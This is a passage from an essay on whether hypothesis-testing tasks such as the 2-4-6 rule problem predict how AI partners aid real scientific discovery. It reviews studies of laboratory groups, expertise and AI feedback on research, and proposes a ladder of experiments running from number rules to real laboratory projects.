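Group discussion provides the best evidence that rule-discovery tasks and real research share a mechanism. At one meeting, a scientist working on HIV drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. In that laboratory, 30% of inferences combined premises from more than one person.

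In the autoimmune discovery, the presenter had expected the cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart and the cells that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but both kinds turned up in both places. (Dunbar changed the names of the diseases to keep the laboratory anonymous.) The head of the laboratory asked how that could happen. Together, the members worked out that entering an organ and starting the disease must be separate mechanisms, though everyone had assumed they were one.

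The pairs Okada and Simon studied likewise spent more time than single students on alternatives and arguments about evidence. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* reports a similar benefit in a card game. In its two experiments, having a kibitzer, an onlooker who interferes, more than doubled the rate at which people discovered rules. Kibitzers seem to have helped by playing more informative cards and perhaps by making players less sure of themselves.

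Dunbar had no comparison group, however, so we don't know what the presenters would have concluded after another week alone. He suspects that groups do poorly in many psychology experiments because their members are strangers working on an arbitrary problem, and he predicts that people with overlapping but different knowledge would do better. If he is right, a benchmark that pairs strangers will underestimate how much human partners help and make AI partners look better by comparison.

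### Scientists on artificial problems

Scientists still seem to seek confirmation when they take part in psychologists' experiments. Mahoney and DeMonbreun, in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared the reasoning of 30 scientists with that of 15 Protestant ministers who had relatively little education. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* lists this among the studies based on the 2-4-6 task. According to *Publication Prejudices*, the study did little to challenge Francis Bacon's observation, more than three centuries earlier, that scientists are prone to confirmatory bias. The same article describes a national survey in which most scientists strongly preferred "confirmatory" experiments, and over half did not recognise that a failed prediction counts logically against the hypothesis behind it.

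Klayman and Ha showed that it is often sensible to prefer a test that one expects to succeed. A scientist can also fail to recognise a form of argument on a questionnaire but still take a failed prediction seriously in the laboratory, as the scientists Dunbar studied did. If people who do science well don't score better on these tasks, a person's score is little evidence of how they would do in a laboratory.

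*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) used a problem much closer to real science. People remember material better if they study it in sessions spread over time, and psychologists did not know why. Participants read two theories of this spacing effect and had up to 40 minutes to test them in a simulated laboratory. They could vary six things, such as the time between study sessions and the delay before the memory test. A mathematical model of memory produced the results, with some random error.

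Four participants were psychologists who studied memory, and six were psychologists in other fields. The other 30 were undergraduates, whom Schunn and Anderson divided by their scores on a standard mathematics test:

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher scores | Students with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
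| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Correct about the effects of single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |

Nearly all the lower-scoring students designed experiments without mentioning the theories they were supposed to test. Students could interpret the effect of a single variable almost as well as the experts, but they were more likely than the experts to miss effects that depended on two variables together, or to mistake random error for such effects.

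Psychologists from other fields had the same general skills as the memory researchers but lacked their knowledge. For example, they did not always match the range of delays to the range of study intervals, although this was important under one of the theories. All four memory researchers rejected the theory that was false in the simulation, and far fewer of the other participants did.

Ten experts is a small sample, and all were psychologists. The two groups of students also differed so much from each other that training can't be the only difference between experts and students. In *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, Schunn and Anderson compared 22 psychology students who had not taken a research methods course with 41 who had just finished one. Those who had taken the course were almost twice as likely to mention a theory while designing their first experiment, but many of them still never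 mentioned one.

The comparison suggests that different people would need different help. A partner that asks how an experiment bears on the theories could help most of the students with lower scores, but none of the experts, who already considered this. Advice about which variables matter in memory research could help everyone except the memory researchers. Reminders that work as intended may therefore show a large benefit in a benchmark that uses only undergraduates, but not help scientists.

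General skill is also not enough without knowledge of the field. Schunn and Anderson recount a 1983 study in which chemists asked how to improve Soviet farming did no better than undergraduates. In a 1993 study in which psychologists designed taste tests for cola, those who did not specialize in the senses produced logical designs that were unlikely to work in practice.

### What simple tasks leave out

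Schunn and Anderson defend artificial tasks because they offer control and statistical power. Scientists are rarely available as participants, and nobody can rearrange their laboratories for an experiment. A study of scientists at work usually covers one problem in one laboratory, so it is hard to know whether its findings would hold elsewhere. The autoimmune discovery happened once, so Dunbar could not rerun the meeting without the laboratory head's question.

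Dunbar objects that the 2-4-6 task has arbitrary rules, involves no scientific knowledge, and makes the links between hypothesis, experiment and data too straightforward. His observations suggest that the task leaves out the roles of theory, experimental failure and colleagues. Scientists paid attention to a result that challenged a core assumption of their field even early in a project, so theory affects which surprises they take seriously. Instruments and procedures also fail, and scientists used ten of the 99 analogies to fix an experiment that had gone wrong. Colleagues share enough knowledge to challenge a scientist's conclusion, while their differences help them suggest another.

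The simulated laboratories described earlier have some of these features, but they can't let participants choose the problem. Dunbar thinks the scientists he observed were so productive because they chose difficult topics and ran a mixture of risky and safe experiments. In a rule-discovery task, the experimenter has already chosen the problem, so the results don't show whether an AI partner has excellent judgement about what to work on or would steer scientists towards easy problems.

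Drawing on the work of the historian Thomas Kuhn, Liang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scientific work: solving puzzles by accepted methods, evaluating anomalies, and searching for new concepts. Most rule-discovery tasks are of the first kind. Tasks with false results include a little of the second, and tasks that require a new representation include a little of the third.

Dunbar argues for using both methods, with observation as a source of ideas to test in the laboratory. That seems right, because leaving something out of a laboratory task can affect the two claims differently. Leaving out broken instruments makes the benefit of a partner look larger than it would be in research, but it need not change how the partner helps someone choose a test. Leaving out prior knowledge is more serious, since a scientist with good reasons for a hypothesis might reject a suggestion that a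 student would accept.

### Field studies of AI in research

The best-controlled evidence on AI in real research comes from the experiment in which Wang and colleagues emailed authors AI feedback on randomly chosen preprints. The feedback increased revisions by 12.55%, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. This average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

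The effect was clearest among authors outside English-speaking countries, whose revisions rose by about 20%, and early-career authors, whose revisions rose by about 19%. It was not statistically significant among established authors or those in English-speaking countries. These authors may already get plenty of comments from colleagues, much as the expert psychologists did not need reminders about the theories.

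The control group received no email, so the feedback may have worked partly by reminding authors of their paper. Wang and colleagues considered sending emails without content but expected authors to treat them as spam. An exploratory analysis found somewhat more substantive changes in the feedback group, which suggests that authors used the comments. The feedback also arrived one to five months after authors posted their papers, when most of the hypotheses and tests were already settled. The experiment measured revision and later use of AI in writing, but not discovery.

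Chen and colleagues' October 2026 study of research proposals looked at an earlier stage of research. Each of its 35 student teams handed in a proposal and then a revised version a week later. AI-assisted proposals had a 0.04-point advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. Revision raised scores by 0.18 points across all teams. The study therefore can't rule out that AI raises scores by twice as much as a week of revision, or that it lowers them.

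Ratings of proposals from teams with AI rose from 3.39 to 3.52, and ratings of proposals from the other teams rose from 3.29 to 3.53. The difference in improvement could easily be chance. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted proposals as slightly more novel and slightly less feasible, but neither difference was clear. The ratings measured how good the plans looked, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they led to a discovery.

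The two studies suggest that any average benefit of AI partners in research may be hard to detect, but neither shows whether AI partners help people make discoveries. An experimenter who finds a 35-point gain on number-rule tasks should not expect to see a similar gain in a field study of ordinary size.

### What the attack on HAWK can't tell us

Sometimes a partnership has clearly made a discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find, develop and verify. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of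 recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The human contribution was mostly project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one of them rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

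To judge the partnership, we would need the success rates of the researcher alone, the model alone and the two together. One success is compatible with almost any values of these rates. The researcher would probably have failed alone, but the model might have found the attack without advice, or an expert might have guided it there in ten hours. Anthropic also lists successful attacks on other ciphers, but we can't infer from a list of successes how many attempts failed.

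A benchmark can supply some of the missing rates. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models attempted CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks, and broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier. They also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the second tier. These results are for models working alone. To measure what the partnership adds, cryptographers would have to attempt the same schemes with and without a model.

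Anthropic's second result raises a different possibility, that people may help by getting a model to keep working on a hard problem. The same model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, almost without human input. At first it gave up because it judged there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. Later messages told it not to switch to another cipher or settle for simple attacks, and none of this advice involved cryptography.

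The researcher may have helped by persisting and refusing to accept an easier problem, or the messages may have made no difference. An experimenter could test this by running the model many times, sometimes with a person and sometimes with a script that sends "keep looking for something new" at fixed intervals. The script would do the same job as the placebo partner in the proposed benchmark.

The two attacks also differed in how easily people could check them. Anyone can run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers a key. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In a rule-discovery task, a program checks the answer instantly, so the benchmark leaves out the work of checking a result, which may become the slowest part of research with AI.

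### Tasks with checkable answers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Success at rule discovery is easy to verify, so AI systems may do much better at it than at research.

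The evidence for the gap is still thin. It depends partly on reviewers' opinions, and in the student study, individual reviewers agreed with the panel's average about the best proposal on a question only 70% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and the results could change quickly. Rule discovery is not entirely verifiable for participants, either. The experimenter knows the rule, but participants who aren't told whether they are right have to decide when the evidence is good enough, as scientists do.

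If the gap is real, a benchmark could overestimate how much AI improves people's results (augmentation) and underestimate how much people improve the AI system's (synergy). People who do better on number rules by copying the AI system's answers will gain less in research, where fewer of its answers are right and the errors are harder to spot. But people also have more to add when the AI system is weaker.

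### From number triples to real projects

A series of experiments, each closer to real research than the last, could test both claims. Each would use the same AI partner, including versions that offer only hypotheses, only tests or only requests for evidence. If the mechanism carries over, the version that helps in one experiment should also help in the next, though perhaps less.

| Experiment | What it adds | Result that would support transfer | Result that would undermine it |
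|---|---|---|---|
| Students look for number rules | Nothing; this is the starting point | The partner beats the placebo, and one version accounts for most of the gain | The placebo helps just as much |
| Scientists look for the same rules | Research experience | The same version helps scientists | Scientists gain nothing, or a different version helps them |
| Scientists use a simulated laboratory in their own field | Theory, prior knowledge and some false results | The partner leads people to better tests, and more of them find the mechanism | People reject its suggestions, or it persuades them to dismiss true results |
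| Scientists identify samples whose composition only the experimenter knows | Real instruments, costs and days of work | More correct answers for the same budget | Better tests but no more correct answers, because most failures are technical |
| Laboratories use the partner on projects chosen at random | Colleagues, choice of problem and no known answer | More findings that other laboratories confirm | More papers or revisions, but no more confirmed findings |

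The first experiment is the benchmark proposed in the previous section. The second is easy to run and worth doing early, because it changes only the participants. If the benefit disappears in the second experiment, the problem is that students lack skills scientists already have, and a more realistic task won't restore the benefit. If it disappears only in the simulated laboratory, the likely cause is prior knowledge or false results, and the experimenter can remove one of them to find out which.

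The fourth experiment is the last one with a known answer. A chemist could prepare a mixture and ask other chemists to identify its contents with ordinary equipment and a fixed budget. Someone else has still chosen the puzzle, but a wrong result could now come from the instrument, the sample or the reasoning, and the participants would have to work out which.

Testing AI partners on real projects would take far more effort. Suppose that 20% of projects normally lead to a finding that another laboratory confirms, and that an AI partner raises this to 30%. By the formula used for the benchmark, an experiment would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Dunbar followed 19 projects in a year. Confirmation could also take years, and by then the AI system would be out of date.

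Laboratories could learn something sooner by randomly choosing which meetings, rather than which projects, include an AI partner. As in Dunbar's study, an interviewer would record the presenter's conclusions before and after each meeting. A year later, scientists who didn't know which meetings had included the partner would judge which conclusions had held up. If the partner changed many conclusions but the new ones held up no better than the old, it would have changed what scientists believed without helping them discover anything.
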